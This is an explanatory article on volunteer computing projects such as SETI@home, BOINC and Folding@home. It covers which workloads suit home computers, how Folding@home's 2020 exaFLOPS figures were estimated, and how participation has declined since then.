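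The question suited donated computers because the researchers wanted to know how much the warming predicted by their climate model depends on its settings. A single supercomputer run, however fast, would have given only one value, so they needed many runs with different settings. Their first results, in 2005, drew on more than 2,000 simulations. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warmed the model's climate by anything from less than 2°C to more than 11°C, depending on the settings.

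Rosetta@home, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, predicts the shapes of proteins. Each host starts from a different random arrangement of the same protein and searches for shapes with low energy, and the laboratory keeps the best ones. The hosts can work independently because no search depends on the results of another. In 2006 the laboratory entered CASP7, a contest to predict protein structures before they are published. The volunteers' computers allowed it, for the first time, to refine its models in full atomic detail for most of the proteins in the contest. For several small proteins, the predictions came close to atomic accuracy.

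The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search needs even less data. In the simplest form of its test, the server sends an exponent p, and the host reports whether 2^p − 1 is prime, along with a short check value. In October 2024 the search found the largest prime known at the time, 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. The discoverer, Luke Durant, used GPUs in data centres, so this success is not evidence of what home computers can do.

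The prime search also shows how much depends on the way the work is divided. Testing a number of this size takes about 136 million successive squarings, each starting from the result of the last. The number being squared takes up 17 MB. If two home computers shared one test and sent just that much data after every squaring, each transfer would take two seconds on a 68-megabit connection, and the transfers alone would take more than eight years. The project avoids this by giving whole candidates to different hosts, which speeds up the search but not any individual test.

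MilkyWay@home sends each host a small set of numbers that describe a possible history of a stream of stars. The host simulates that history and returns a score for how well it matches the real stars. Each job needs very little data, so it passes the test easily. However, the scores from earlier jobs determine which sets of numbers are worth trying next, and the formula leaves out this dependence. Travis Desell's asynchronous genetic search handles it by using whichever scores have arrived. The Orphan–Chenab stream formed when the Milky Way tore apart a small galaxy, and in 2022 astronomers used the project to estimate that galaxy's mass at about 20 million times that of the Sun.

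### Work that did not fit

Many scientific programs are tightly coupled. They divide one calculation among many processors, which exchange messages as they work, usually through a standard set of functions called MPI (Message Passing Interface). Several people suggested running such programs on BOINC. The most serious attempt was Volpex, which Jaspal Subhlok ran for several years at the University of Houston. Volpex produced the message system that Kanna, Subhlok and Gabriel tested.

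Volpex protected against unreliable hosts mainly by running each part of the program on more than one of them. Suppose a program uses 100 hosts, one for each part, and each host has a 1% chance of dropping out in an hour. The chance that all of them last the hour is 37%. If two hosts run each part, and the program fails only when both hosts running the same part drop out, the chance of getting through the hour rises to 99%.

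But duplication can't make a home connection faster, and it only partly helps with slow machines, since a part of the program still has to wait if both of its hosts are slow. Volpex did run a real MPI program, though Anderson notes that the environment was limited. The project led to a doctoral thesis and a few papers, but no volunteer project adopted it.

A job can need too much memory for home computers even if it sends little data. SETI@home's programmers had to consider memory limits even though their files were smaller than a megabyte. When they wrote the pulse search, typical home processors had only 32 to 256 kilobytes of cache, the small, very fast memory next to the processor. The standard method ran badly on such machines, so the team wrote its own, which needed more additions but kept most of its data within 64 kilobytes. Korpela and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may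 have lasted for only one generation of processors.

Home computers now have thousands of times more memory, but their owners' programs use it too. When BOINC projects began packaging their software in virtual machines, the virtual machines used a lot of memory and slowed many volunteers' computers. Splitting a large job across several hosts would reduce the memory each one needs, but the network would then limit the job's speed. An RTX 5090 reads its own memory about 210,000 times as fast as a 68-megabit connection can deliver data from another machine.

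Anderson also designed a way to use the hosts for long-term storage of large files. Since a host may disappear forever, the system has to keep spare pieces from which it can rebuild the lost ones. The usual codes require a server to reassemble the entire file first, which defeats much of the purpose of storing it on the hosts, so he worked out a scheme that rebuilds only small parts at a time. BOINC is ready for projects that need storage more than computing, but so far there haven't been any.

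In urgent work, as in SETI@home's second stage, the last few results can hold up a whole batch. Superlink@Technion, a project in Israel, dealt with this by not relying only on volunteers. Its scheduler could also send each job to the researcher's own computer, a local cluster, machines at other institutions or Amazon's cloud. It took queue lengths and deadlines into account, so urgent jobs didn't have to depend on home computers.

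Another approach is to compute results before anyone asks for them. The staff of nanoHUB, a website where scientists run simulations of very small structures, considered using volunteers' computers to calculate results for a range of possible inputs, so that scientists could explore them immediately. Anderson considered BOINC perfect for the task, and the technical work was finished, but nanoHUB never put the system into regular use. The method would work only for questions that someone could predict.

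Private data is a different kind of obstacle because faster machines or connections would not remove it. A host normally has to hold data in readable form to compute with it, and the computer's owner can inspect its memory. Replication increases the exposure because it sends each job to at least two strangers. SETI@home could ignore this problem because nobody would be harmed if a volunteer looked at its radio recordings.

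Privacy rules helped end a volunteer computing project at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs supercomputers for academic researchers. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation funded a plan to send some of the centre's work to volunteers. The first employee in charge left after about a year without making any progress. The second got the system working, but the centre had chosen a biomedical application whose privacy rules did not allow it to run on BOINC. She later left too, and the project ended soon afterwards, so staff turnover clearly contributed as well. The case doesn't rule out all medical research, since studying the shape of a protein, for example, doesn't require anyone's medical records.

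Anderson, who added features to BOINC to help companies that tried to sell volunteers' computing power, writes that potential buyers generally did not want to use home computers because their data would not be private there. He did not object to the business itself, and a Chinese start-up called Anbince paid his salary for a couple of years. Anbince planned to offer cloud services from a huge number of Chinese home computers, but it failed to attract investors and gave up.

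Charity Engine paid computer owners with lottery tickets for a large prize, because an ordinary computer earns only a dollar or two per month, too little to interest most people. It also bundled its software with computer games. These methods brought in computers but did nothing to reassure customers about their data, and Anderson describes the company's success as limited. His is one insider's account of several companies, and he also cites competition from commercial clouds as a reason volunteer computing failed to grow. Still, a shortage of willing owners does not seem to have been what stopped these businesses.

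The company Ankr tried to solve the privacy problem. Some modern processors have a protected area where a program can work on data that the computer's owner cannot read, and Ankr planned to run its customers' jobs there. Anderson thought the plan was doomed because these systems are extremely complex and the protected area has little memory. Ankr has since moved on to other business.

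## Folding@home and the exascale surge of 2020

Folding@home simulates how proteins move, which at first seems a poor job for home computers. A protein is a long chain of small units called residues, and its function in the body depends on how the chain folds and how the folded shape flexes. The project uses molecular dynamics. A program starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, calculates the forces between them, moves each atom a tiny distance, then repeats the process. Atoms vibrate so quickly that one step can cover only a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). The project's coronavirus simulations used steps of 4 femtoseconds, so a single microsecond of motion took 250 million steps, each of which had to finish before the next could begin.

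Even the fastest proteins take microseconds to fold, and others take milliseconds. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (Larson, Snow and colleagues, 2009) estimates that a processor in the project's early years could simulate about one nanosecond per day. At that rate, simulating ten microseconds would take 27 years.

Adding computers does little to speed up a single simulation, because the forces between the atoms tightly couple the computation. Larson and colleagues wrote that such programs could use tens to hundreds of processors at most, even with fast connections between them. Over the internet, one 71-millisecond round trip per step would add nearly seven months of waiting to each simulated microsecond.

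Other scientists used better machines to address the problem. According to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*, a review of simulation methods, the first one-microsecond simulation of a protein in water took two months on a parallel supercomputer in 1998. Later a team built Anton, a supercomputer designed only for molecular dynamics, which simulated a millisecond in one continuous run. Folding@home had many processors but only slow links between them, so its founders looked for a way to study long processes with many short runs.

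### From short runs to long processes

Vijay Pande's group began with the simplest case, a protein that is either unfolded or folded. Such a protein spends nearly all its time waiting, and the change itself is quick. The wait has no memory, so a protein that has been unfolded for five microseconds is no closer to folding than one that has just started. If k is the folding rate, the probability density for folding at time t is

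P(t) = k·e^(−kt).

For the first of M independent simulations to fold, it is

P(t) = M·k·e^(−M·k·t),

which is the same formula with a rate M times as high. Larson and colleagues gave the example of a folding event that would take 30 years to simulate on one processor and about 10 days on 1,000.

Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, and 1,000 computers each simulate 100 nanoseconds of it. Each run has about a 1% chance of folding, so about ten of them will. Ten folding events in a total of 100 microseconds gives the correct rate of one per 10 microseconds, even though each run covered only a hundredth of the average folding time.

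The method fails if the protein has to pass through an intermediate shape. Suppose it takes five microseconds on average to reach the intermediate and another five to fold from there. The average folding time is still 10 microseconds, but the protein now has to make two rare transitions within a 100-nanosecond run, and the chance of that is about 0.02%. The same 1,000 runs would probably contain no folding event.

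Real proteins turned out to be like this. *Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023), a review of the project's first twenty years by its founder, its current director and a colleague, reports that even the simplest proteins had intermediate shapes, some of which lasted much longer than a single run. An early remedy was to wait until one simulation reached the intermediate and then restart all the others from there. This restored the full speed-up, but every host's next job then depended on the result from one host.

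The lasting solution was the Markov state model, which Pande's group first used in a 2004 paper. The model is a network of shapes, with an estimated probability of moving from each shape to each other shape within a fixed interval called the lag time. To build one, researchers sort snapshots from all the runs into groups of similar shapes and count how often a run moves from one group to another.

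A small example shows how this works. Suppose hosts start 1,000 runs from each of three shapes, and each run lasts 100 nanoseconds, which is also the lag time. The runs end as follows:

| Starting shape | Ends unfolded | Ends intermediate | Ends folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 960 | 20 |
| Folded | 0 | 10 | 990 |

None of the unfolded proteins folded completely. But the counts are enough to calculate how long folding takes. Let a be the average number of intervals needed to reach the folded shape from the unfolded one, and b the number needed from the intermediate. Each is one interval plus the average time remaining from wherever the protein is at the end of it:

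a = 1 + 0.98a + 0.02b

b = 1 + 0.02a + 0.96b

The solution is a = 150 and b = 100, so an unfolded protein takes 150 intervals, or 15 microseconds, to fold. With the same probabilities, the protein in the long run spends half its time folded and a quarter in each of the other shapes.

In this example, the method shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. The 3,000 runs add up to 300 microseconds, twenty times the average folding time. If each computer simulates one nanosecond per day, 3,000 computers would finish the runs in 100 days. A single computer would need 41 years to simulate 15 microseconds, and that simulation would include about one folding event, too few to estimate an average.

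The calculation assumes that the protein's next move depends only on its current shape, which is what "Markov" means here. The probabilities will be misleading if the researchers group two shapes that behave differently, or choose a lag time so short that the protein's earlier shapes still affect its next move. Each run also has to last at least as long as the lag time, which limits how finely the method can divide a simulation.

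Researchers can test the choice of lag time by building the model with several values and checking that its timescales stop changing. They did this for NTL9, a 39-residue protein that folds in about a millisecond. They sorted the snapshots into 100,000 small clusters and merged them into 2,000 larger states. Once the lag time exceeded about 10 nanoseconds, the timescale of the model's slowest process levelled off at around one millisecond, close to the folding time measured in the laboratory. The protein had folded from start to finish in only a few of the runs.

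With this method, each host needs only a starting shape and can simulate it without contacting the others. Sukrit Singh, who set up most of the project's coronavirus simulations and helped run its network, explains in *Citizen Scientists Create an Exascale Computer to Combat COVID-19* that hosts communicate with the servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days.

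### Choosing where to start the next runs

A protein spends most of its time in a few common shapes, so simulations started at random mostly repeat what researchers already know. Adaptive sampling reduces this waste. Researchers run a batch of simulations, build a Markov state model from the results, use the model to choose promising shapes, and start the next batch from those.

Deciding which shapes are promising is difficult. Starting from the ones with the least data helps to find new shapes, but Voelz and colleagues warn that it can use up enormous amounts of computing on shapes the protein rarely adopts. Their group's method, FAST, favours shapes close to what the researchers are looking for, such as a wide opening, while also exploring broadly so that the search doesn't get stuck.

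In 2020 the team used FAST on the coronavirus's spike, the protein on its surface that attaches to human cells. The spike has to open before it can attach, which rarely happens in a simulation. The team ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations, each 40 nanoseconds long, for a total of about 19 microseconds.

These rounds ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The volunteers' computers would have been little use for them, because only 22 runs were in progress at a time and the next round couldn't start until the team had analysed the last. The team then picked a varied set of shapes from the cloud runs and sent them to volunteers as starting points. The volunteers' computers added more than a millisecond of simulation, over 50 times as much as the cloud. The cloud runs found the opening, and the volunteers' runs provided enough data to estimate how often each shape occurs. SETI@home had also used a conventional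 cluster for the stage that required quick answers, but that stage came after the volunteers' part.

Voelz and colleagues put the cost of the cloud runs at about $70,000 and estimate that conventional simulations would have cost well over $3 million to show the same movements. Members of the group that developed FAST made this estimate, and nobody has run those conventional simulations to check it. Some evidence supports it, however, since other scientists who simulated the spike conventionally for about 10 microseconds saw only small movements around the starting shape.

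Extra volunteers shortened the wait between batches on Folding@home. According to Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020), results that had taken weeks or months came back in days during the surge, and the scientists used them to decide what to simulate next. A method that needs 22 rounds would still take a long time at that pace.

### From 30,000 devices to over a million

At the beginning of 2020, about 30,000 devices were taking part in Folding@home. John Chodera's laboratory started the first coronavirus simulations in February. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that over 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks of the announcement. In less than three months, the total passed one million.

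Folding@home announced on 25 March that it had passed one exaFLOPS, but not all of this power came from home computers. According to Merritt's NVIDIA blog article *Virus War Goes Viral*, NVIDIA had released a version of the software that companies and supercomputing centres could run on their own clusters. Folding@home described its contributors as ranging from supercomputers to home PCs. The larger machines' share is unclear, so the total is an upper limit on what home computers contributed.

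The figure of a million devices also needs some care, because the project's growth graph plots the cumulative number of users, including those no longer active. After ten years of operation, Folding@home (2010) listed 5.7 million processors in total, of which about 449,000 (8%) were active.

For the peak in 2020, the team gives a count of active hardware, with about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores running simulations.

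### What the exaFLOPS figures count

Nobody measured how many operations these machines performed. Volunteers turn their computers on and off at will, and the hosts don't report to the servers during a job. The team therefore counted the GPUs and processor cores that took part within a three-day window and multiplied each number by an assumed speed. It used 1.672 teraFLOPS for a GPU and 0.0127 teraFLOPS for a core:

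280,000 × 1.672 + 4,800,000 × 0.0127 ≈ 529,000 teraFLOPS, or 0.53 exaFLOPS.

This figure counts native operations, the ones the hardware actually carries out. The team's published figure of 1.01 exaFLOPS counts "x86-equivalent" operations, the number that an x86 processor, the kind found in most PCs, would have needed for the same work. The two counts differ because a GPU has special circuits for some functions, such as exponentials, that take an x86 processor many operations. Converting to x86-equivalent operations raises the assumed speed of a GPU to 3.53 teraFLOPS and the total to about 1.05 exaFLOPS, which matches the published figure to within the rounding of the counts. The conversion is reasonable for comparing how fast two chips run this particular program, but the native figure is a better guide for any other use of the hardware.

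Folding@home's website showed a higher total, 2.43 exaFLOPS, in April 2020. This total was also in x86-equivalent operations but included machines active over a longer period. In 2010 the website treated a CPU as active for 50 days after it last returned work, and a GPU for 10 days. In 2020 a participant in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* understood the totals to still include the capacity of every machine active in the last 50 days. Under that rule, if someone installed the program in March, completed one job and removed it, their machine would have counted towards the total for another 50 days.

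If the mix of hardware was the same as in the three-day count, 2.43 exaFLOPS would be about 1.2 exaFLOPS in native operations. Epoch AI used the 2.43 figure in its comparison with the training of GPT-4.

A change to the website also makes the growth look more sudden than it was. In *F@H OS Stats*, another forum thread, a volunteer noted that the format of the statistics page had changed overnight and that the total had jumped from 47,344 to 473,938 teraFLOPS. The number of computers had grown only 3.5-fold, while the average number of cores in each had gone from three to nearly eight. New volunteers alone are unlikely to have raised the average that far in one night, so a new way of counting probably caused much of the jump. Folding@home's timeline still lists about 470 petaFLOPS as a milestone on the way to the exaFLOP.

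The team calls its estimate conservative, and in one respect it is. A GeForce GTX 980, a good graphics card from 2014, can perform 5 teraFLOPS in native operations, three times the assumed speed. But the method treats a machine that worked for one hour in three days as if it had worked for all 72 hours. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and the published data don't show which is larger. The estimate is closer to nominal than to delivered throughput.

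None of these figures is a supercomputer benchmark score. The standard ranking of supercomputers uses High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the whole machine solves one enormous set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic while its processors exchange data throughout. Summit, the fastest supercomputer in early 2020, had a peak speed of 200 petaFLOPS and scored 148.6 petaFLOPS on HPL. Folding@home never ran HPL and would have scored extremely low, because its machines were linked by home internet connections.

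A site moderator objected in the thread *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* that Linpack isn't realistic either, since its mathematics is simple and spreads easily over all the cores. That is fair, because a Linpack score doesn't measure how well a machine simulates proteins. But unlike Folding@home's figures, the score does show that all the processors can work together on one problem.

Frontier was the first supercomputer to pass one exaFLOPS on the standard test. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* gives its speed as 1.19 exaFLOPS, from about 9,400 computing nodes in 74 cabinets. Whether it was the first to reach an exaFLOPS at all depends on the type of arithmetic. Merritt mentions that Summit had already reached 3.3 exaFLOPS on AI work that used lower-precision numbers.

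### Shortages of servers and work

Folding@home soon had more computers than it could use. In March 2020, one volunteer in the forum thread *out of work?????* reported going 24 hours without a job, and another reported at least 48. A site administrator explained in the thread *COVID-19* that so many people had joined that requests for jobs exceeded the supply.

Part of the problem was the servers, which the project had built for about 30,000 devices. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and several other companies helped it expand, and Pure Storage provided a system to hold the data.

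Adding servers did not create more work to distribute. One long-standing volunteer pointed out that researchers had to create new work units and that the process didn't seem to be automatic. To set up a new protein, researchers placed a starting structure in a simulated box of water, adjusted the atoms to remove excessive forces, and ran a short simulation to let everything settle. For some proteins, they also had to model missing parts or build the whole structure from that of a related protein.

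The shortage continued after the exaFLOP announcement. *Update Extremeoverclocking --> Regarding all the Zeros* reproduces a notice posted nine days later, on 3 April, by a website that tracks the project's statistics. According to the notice, the project had been adding servers, but the writer thought that the idle machines still far exceeded the new capacity. Some volunteers feared that newcomers would see the program doing nothing and uninstall it. At least one experienced member removed it for a while so that newer ones could have the work.

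These idle periods widen the gap between estimated and delivered throughput. The three-day count would omit a computer that never received a job, but it would fully include one that finished one job and then waited two days for another.

Folding@home also increased its output in 2020 by adding software support for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics cards. According to the project, this made most simulations on those cards 15% to 30% faster, and some of the drug calculations 50% to 400% faster. These gains would not have changed the estimate in exaFLOPS, because it is based on a fixed speed for each card.

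### What the simulations found

The volunteers' computers produced 0.1 seconds of simulated time, or 25 trillion steps of 4 femtoseconds. Across a million devices, that would average 100 nanoseconds each. Folding@home says the total is over 100,000 times as much data as in a typical simulation paper.

The 0.1 seconds is a total for more than two dozen proteins and combinations of proteins, and each run was far shorter. Singh lists 6.4 milliseconds for a 64,791-atom simulation of one copy of the virus's main protease, an enzyme that cuts the virus's long proteins into working pieces. The enzyme that copies the virus's genetic material required 186,622 atoms, and volunteers' computers simulated 3.3 milliseconds of its motion.

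The simulations predicted that the spike opens much further than laboratory images had shown. Of the three coronaviruses the team compared, the 2003 SARS virus had its spike open most often, followed by SARS-CoV-2. The spike of NL63, a milder virus, opened so rarely that the simulations never showed it in a position to attach to a human cell. The researchers proposed that an open spike attaches to cells more easily but is also more exposed to antibodies, though three viruses are too few to establish this trade-off as a rule.

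Wide opening would also explain how the antibody CR3022 can attach to the spike. Its binding site is buried in the laboratory images but exposed in many of the simulated shapes. The scientists already knew about this antibody, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

A stronger test came in 2025. The biotechnology company Generate designed an antibody for one of the hidden surfaces that the simulations had predicted, then imaged it attached to an open spike. Folding@home's *Experimental confirmation of spike dynamics* presents this as confirmation of the prediction. The images are good evidence that the surface exists and that an antibody can reach it. However, Max Zimmerman, who had led the original simulations, was on the Generate team, so the test wasn't fully independent. And because the images show a spike with an antibody attached, they don't show how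 often a spike opens that far by itself.

The team's other main prediction was that the virus's proteins contain more than 50 "cryptic pockets," hollows that open only some of the time and don't appear in the usual laboratory images. A drug might be able to bind in them. One is in Nsp16, an enzyme that helps the virus hide from the immune system. When this pocket opens in the simulations, it closes another that the enzyme needs in order to work, so a drug that held it open could disable the enzyme. The viruses that cause SARS and MERS have the same pocket, and similar human proteins lack it.

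One reason to take these predictions seriously is that laboratory experiments confirmed the group's earlier predictions of hidden pockets in β-lactamases, which are enzymes that break down antibiotics, and in an Ebola virus protein. The researchers also repeated the simulations of the coronavirus's main protease with different formulas for the forces between atoms and found the pockets again. This checks the calculation but can't replace an experiment. *COVID-19*, Folding@home's overview of its work on the disease, reports laboratory confirmation for the opening of the spike but mentions none for the coronavirus pockets.

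### The search for a drug

Folding@home also joined the COVID Moonshot, an open collaboration to develop a patent-free drug against the virus's main protease. The work began with images from Diamond Light Source, a British research centre, showing small molecules attached to the enzyme. Chemists and members of the public suggested compounds, and Folding@home calculated which were likely to bind tightly enough to work. Laboratories then made and tested the most promising.

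Researchers can judge a compound quickly by fitting it into a fixed model of the protein. Folding@home instead used free energy calculations, which simulate the motion of both the compound and the protein. These are in principle far more accurate, but they take so much computation that researchers usually do only a few dozen at a time. Voelz and colleagues report that the project screened tens of thousands of candidates. The work suited volunteers' computers well because each compound was an independent job.

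By the end of 2020 the collaboration had several compounds that worked in laboratory tests, and the first animal experiments were under way. In September 2021 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, gave it $10 million for further preclinical tests, which come before any human trial. The main scientific result appeared in *Science* in 2023, when *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* (Boby, Fearon and colleagues, 2023) described strong inhibitors of the enzyme.

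Folding@home deserves some of the credit for these compounds, but it is hard to say how much, because the chemists, imaging and laboratory tests were also essential. Even an exaFLOPS of computing could speed up only one stage of developing a drug, and the collaboration did not produce a treatment in time for the emergency. Vaccines arrived in late 2020, followed by Paxlovid, a commercial drug for high-risk patients that blocks the same enzyme.

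### After the surge

According to Folding@home's *About* page, volunteers "briefly" built an exaflop computer in 2020. Participation later fell sharply on one large team, from the AnandTech computing forum. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026) reports that the team had 1,481 active users on its best day, 19 April 2020. Its best month since it began tracking monthly figures was January 2024, with 83 active users. A thread of the same name on another forum, *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), shows about 40 active members a day in January 2026, 97% below the peak, even though the team was then running an organised drive to beat its own record.

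The team's output rose even as its membership fell. It earned about 8 billion points in December 2020 and nearly 27 billion in January 2024. In the first three weeks of January 2026 it averaged 913 million a day, about 3.5 times its rate in December 2020. Points exaggerate the increase because the project gives a bonus for returning work quickly, which favours fast graphics cards. Still, the few dozen people who stayed evidently had much more powerful hardware than the typical newcomer of 2020. One team of enthusiasts can't represent the whole project, and people who joined because of the pandemic may have left even faster.

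Folding@home is still running in 2026. Greg Bowman leads it from the University of Pennsylvania, and several other laboratories design and analyse simulations. Together they have published over 200 peer-reviewed papers. The current version of the program is open source and lets volunteers manage all their machines from one web page.

The project's scientific aims have changed as well. AI systems such as AlphaFold can now predict the folded shape of most proteins, so Folding@home uses those predictions as starting points and concentrates on how the proteins move. Researchers have also begun using its simulation data in AI models for biology and drug discovery. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) describes recent work on KRas, a protein prominent in cancer. The simulations showed stable arrangements of KRas beside a second protein. A drug that held the two together could cause the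 cell to destroy KRas, but the finding has not yet led to a treatment.

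## How much computing volunteers supplied, and for how long

Researchers know a good deal about BOINC hosts because each host sends a description of itself whenever it requests work. Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* uses a snapshot of SETI@home's hosts from 10 February 2006. It covers only the 331,785 computers that had completed work in the previous two weeks.

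The average host reached 1.6 gigaFLOPS (billion operations per second) on Whetstone, a standard test of arithmetic speed. It had 819 MB of memory, of which SETI@home used about 32 MB, and it downloaded data at 289 kilobits per second. The download rate also depended on the speed of the project's server, so some owners' connections were probably faster.

Owners had labelled about 188,000 of these computers as home machines, 52,000 as work machines and 12,000 as school machines, and had left the rest unlabelled. Two volunteers had 4,770 computers between them.

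BOINC was running 81% of the time on the average host, and for 84% of that time the owner's settings allowed it to compute. By default it stopped computing when someone touched the keyboard or mouse, but about 72% of users had set it to continue. Only 3% restricted it to certain hours of the day.

At these speeds, a job needed about 45,000 operations per byte for the average host to spend as long computing as downloading. For the median graphics card in SETI@home's later records, on today's median connection, the figure is about 130,000. Home connections have become more than a hundred times faster since 2006, but processors have sped up even more, so slow links now rule out some work that would have suited the hosts of 2006.

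### How long hosts stayed

Anderson and Fedak also measured how long hosts lasted, from first contact with the server to last, and found an average of 91 days. This is too low, because they included only hosts that had not contacted the server for at least a month and so left out those that were still active.

Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, had a much longer record, covering 2.7 million SETI@home hosts between January 2006 and September 2010. The number active at any one time stayed between roughly 300,000 and 350,000, so the pool looked stable while about eight times as many computers passed through it. They fitted a formula to the lifetimes. The share of hosts still taking part t days after joining was approximately

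S(t) = exp(−(t/135)^0.58).

By this formula, half of new hosts left within about 72 days, 43% lasted 100 days and 17% lasted a year. The average lifetime was well above the median, at about 213 days, because a minority stayed for years. The exponent of 0.58 is less than one, which means a host became less likely to leave the longer it stayed. About two thirds of the hosts that reached 100 days also reached 200.

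The 2.7 million hosts joined over 56 months, or around 1,500 a day. With an average stay of 213 days, that rate would keep about 320,000 hosts active, which fits the size of the pool.

A project that starts a long computation begins with the hosts it has that day, which include a larger share of long-staying machines than a batch of new recruits would. If the pool is steady, the formula implies that about 28% of them will be gone after 100 days, compared with 57% of new recruits. A project could count on the lower loss only if it already had an established pool. The true losses may have been somewhat smaller, because BOINC treated a computer as a new host if its owner reset the program, and the record cut short the lifetimes of hosts still active in 2010.

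Heien and colleagues noticed that newer and more powerful computers tended to leave sooner, but couldn't explain why. How they measured lifetimes may be part of the reason. A computer that joined in January 2010 could have at most eight months on record, while one that joined in 2006 could have more than four years.

### From nominal to delivered throughput

Added together, the hosts of 2006 had a benchmark speed of 535 teraFLOPS. Anderson and Fedak estimated how much of this SETI@home could use by multiplying it by a series of measured losses:

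| | Share kept | TeraFLOPS left |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark speed of all hosts | | 535 |
| BOINC is running | 0.81 | 433 |
| The owner's settings allow computing | 0.84 | 364 |
| Processor time that other programs leave free | 0.90 | 327 |
| Each job runs on two hosts | 0.50 | 164 |
| Share of BOINC's time given to SETI@home | 0.92 | 150 |

Only the duplicate jobs cause a large loss, but together the losses remove 72% of the total. The method assumes that the losses are independent, which they may not be. In their conclusion, Anderson and Fedak give the hosts' actual sustained rate as 95.5 teraFLOPS, or 18% of the benchmark speed. They don't explain why this differs from the 150 teraFLOPS they had calculated.

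By 2018 graphics cards (GPUs) supplied most of the volunteers' computing power. In September 2009, when BOINC began to record GPUs, about 13% of SETI@home's active hosts reported one. A year later 24% did. Anderson counted 560,000 GPUs among the 700,000 devices in his 2018 survey. The devices' CPUs averaged 16.5 gigaFLOPS each, so running them all nonstop would have supplied less than 12 petaFLOPS. At least 81 of the 93 petaFLOPS must therefore have come from GPUs.

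Overall, the devices delivered 0.13 teraFLOPS each, about 4% of the 3 teraFLOPS that Anderson gives for a new computer. This comparison is harsher than the one for 2006 because Whetstone measures the speed a running program achieves, while 3 teraFLOPS is the hardware's peak speed.

SETI@home's records help explain the rest of the shortfall. Its program ran at about 0.55 teraFLOPS on the median NVIDIA card, so the largest loss, a factor of more than five, probably came from older or cheaper cards and from software that couldn't use a card's full speed. With only four GPUs for every five devices, the average falls to 0.44 teraFLOPS per device. It falls further, to 0.26, if desktop computers are available about 60% of the time, as Anderson estimates.

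That is still twice the delivered figure. Limits set by owners and GPUs without suitable work must each explain part of the gap. BOINC could detect the graphics processors in Android phones, for example, but no project had a program that used them. Phones also computed only when plugged in and fully charged.

Duplicate jobs may have reduced the useful output further. BOINC gives volunteers credit for both copies of a job when the results match. If the 93 petaFLOPS figure also includes both copies, the scientists received fewer distinct results than it suggests.

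### The estimate of hundreds of exaFLOPS

In the same 2018 paper, Anderson calculated how large volunteer computing might become. He started with 2 billion desktop and laptop computers at 3 teraFLOPS each, which is 6,000 exaFLOPS. If 5% to 10% of owners took part and their machines were available 60% of the time, the total would be

6,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 180 exaFLOPS, up to 6,000 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 360 exaFLOPS.

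He called this a near-term potential. It depends on two weak assumptions, one about speed and one about people.

The calculation assumes that every computer runs at the peak speed of a current model and deducts only the time it is unavailable. The devices Anderson counted delivered 0.13 teraFLOPS each after all losses. At that rate, 5% to 10% of 2 billion computers would supply 13 to 27 exaFLOPS, which is less than a tenth of his estimate but would still have been an enormous resource in 2018.

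The participation rate is the bigger problem. It applies to people who have heard of volunteer computing, but the calculation uses it for all computer owners. One source for the rate is a poll by David Toth, a computer scientist who described BOINC to three groups of students at Merrimack College. One description stressed the science, another the competition for credit and the third the community, and according to Anderson they worked about equally well. Roughly 5% of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and 10% to 15% said they might try it. The poll covered only one college and measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

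Actual participation was more than a hundred times lower. The 700,000 devices taking part in 2018 were 0.035% of 2 billion computers. Even during the pandemic, with worldwide publicity and an obvious reason to help, Folding@home reached only a little over a million devices, or about 0.05%.

Anderson had been too optimistic about participation before. In 2006 he and Fedak estimated that about a million computers were taking part, or 0.1% of the billion PCs then in use, and thought that better marketing could raise this share tenfold or a hundredfold. By 2018 the share had fallen by about two thirds.

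### The decline of BOINC

Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid* lists BOINC with about 528,000 active hosts and 5.4 petaFLOPS in August 2010. In the April 2026 update of his history, Anderson writes that the number of computers has fallen from "maybe 700K" to 60,000 and is still falling. He regrets keeping no records, and he remembers the decline as starting around 2007, which is hard to reconcile with his count of 700,000 devices in 2018.

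Published totals for August 2026 are higher than his, with about 131,000 active computers, 25,000 participants and an average of 15 petaFLOPS. Projects define "active" in different ways, which may explain the difference. By either count, BOINC has lost most of its computers since 2018. The higher count works out to 0.12 teraFLOPS per computer, slightly less than in 2018, even though new graphics cards are many times faster. If BOINC measured throughput the same way in both years, faster hardware has not made up for any of the lost machines.

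The number of volunteers fell earlier than the number of computers. SETI@home attracted about a million volunteers in its first years, and in 2018 Anderson put the user base at around 200,000. The people who stayed ran more computers each. The average was 1.8 computers per volunteer on SETI@home in 2006, about 3.5 based on the 2018 figures, and about five based on those for August 2026. Surveys found that most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in information technology.

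Individual projects have lost nearly all the people who ever tried them. LHC@home belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and its *server status* (2025) page listed 178,883 users who had earned credit since the project began, of whom 1,535 had done so recently. GPUGRID simulates proteins on graphics cards, and its *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026) shows about 1,750 active computers.

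Large cumulative totals can hide this turnover. World Community Grid's *By project* (2026) lists 7.7 million devices and 2.7 million years of run time since the project's launch in 2004, an average of 128 days per device. A computer with several processor cores can run several jobs at once, so many of these devices must have worked for much less than 128 days.

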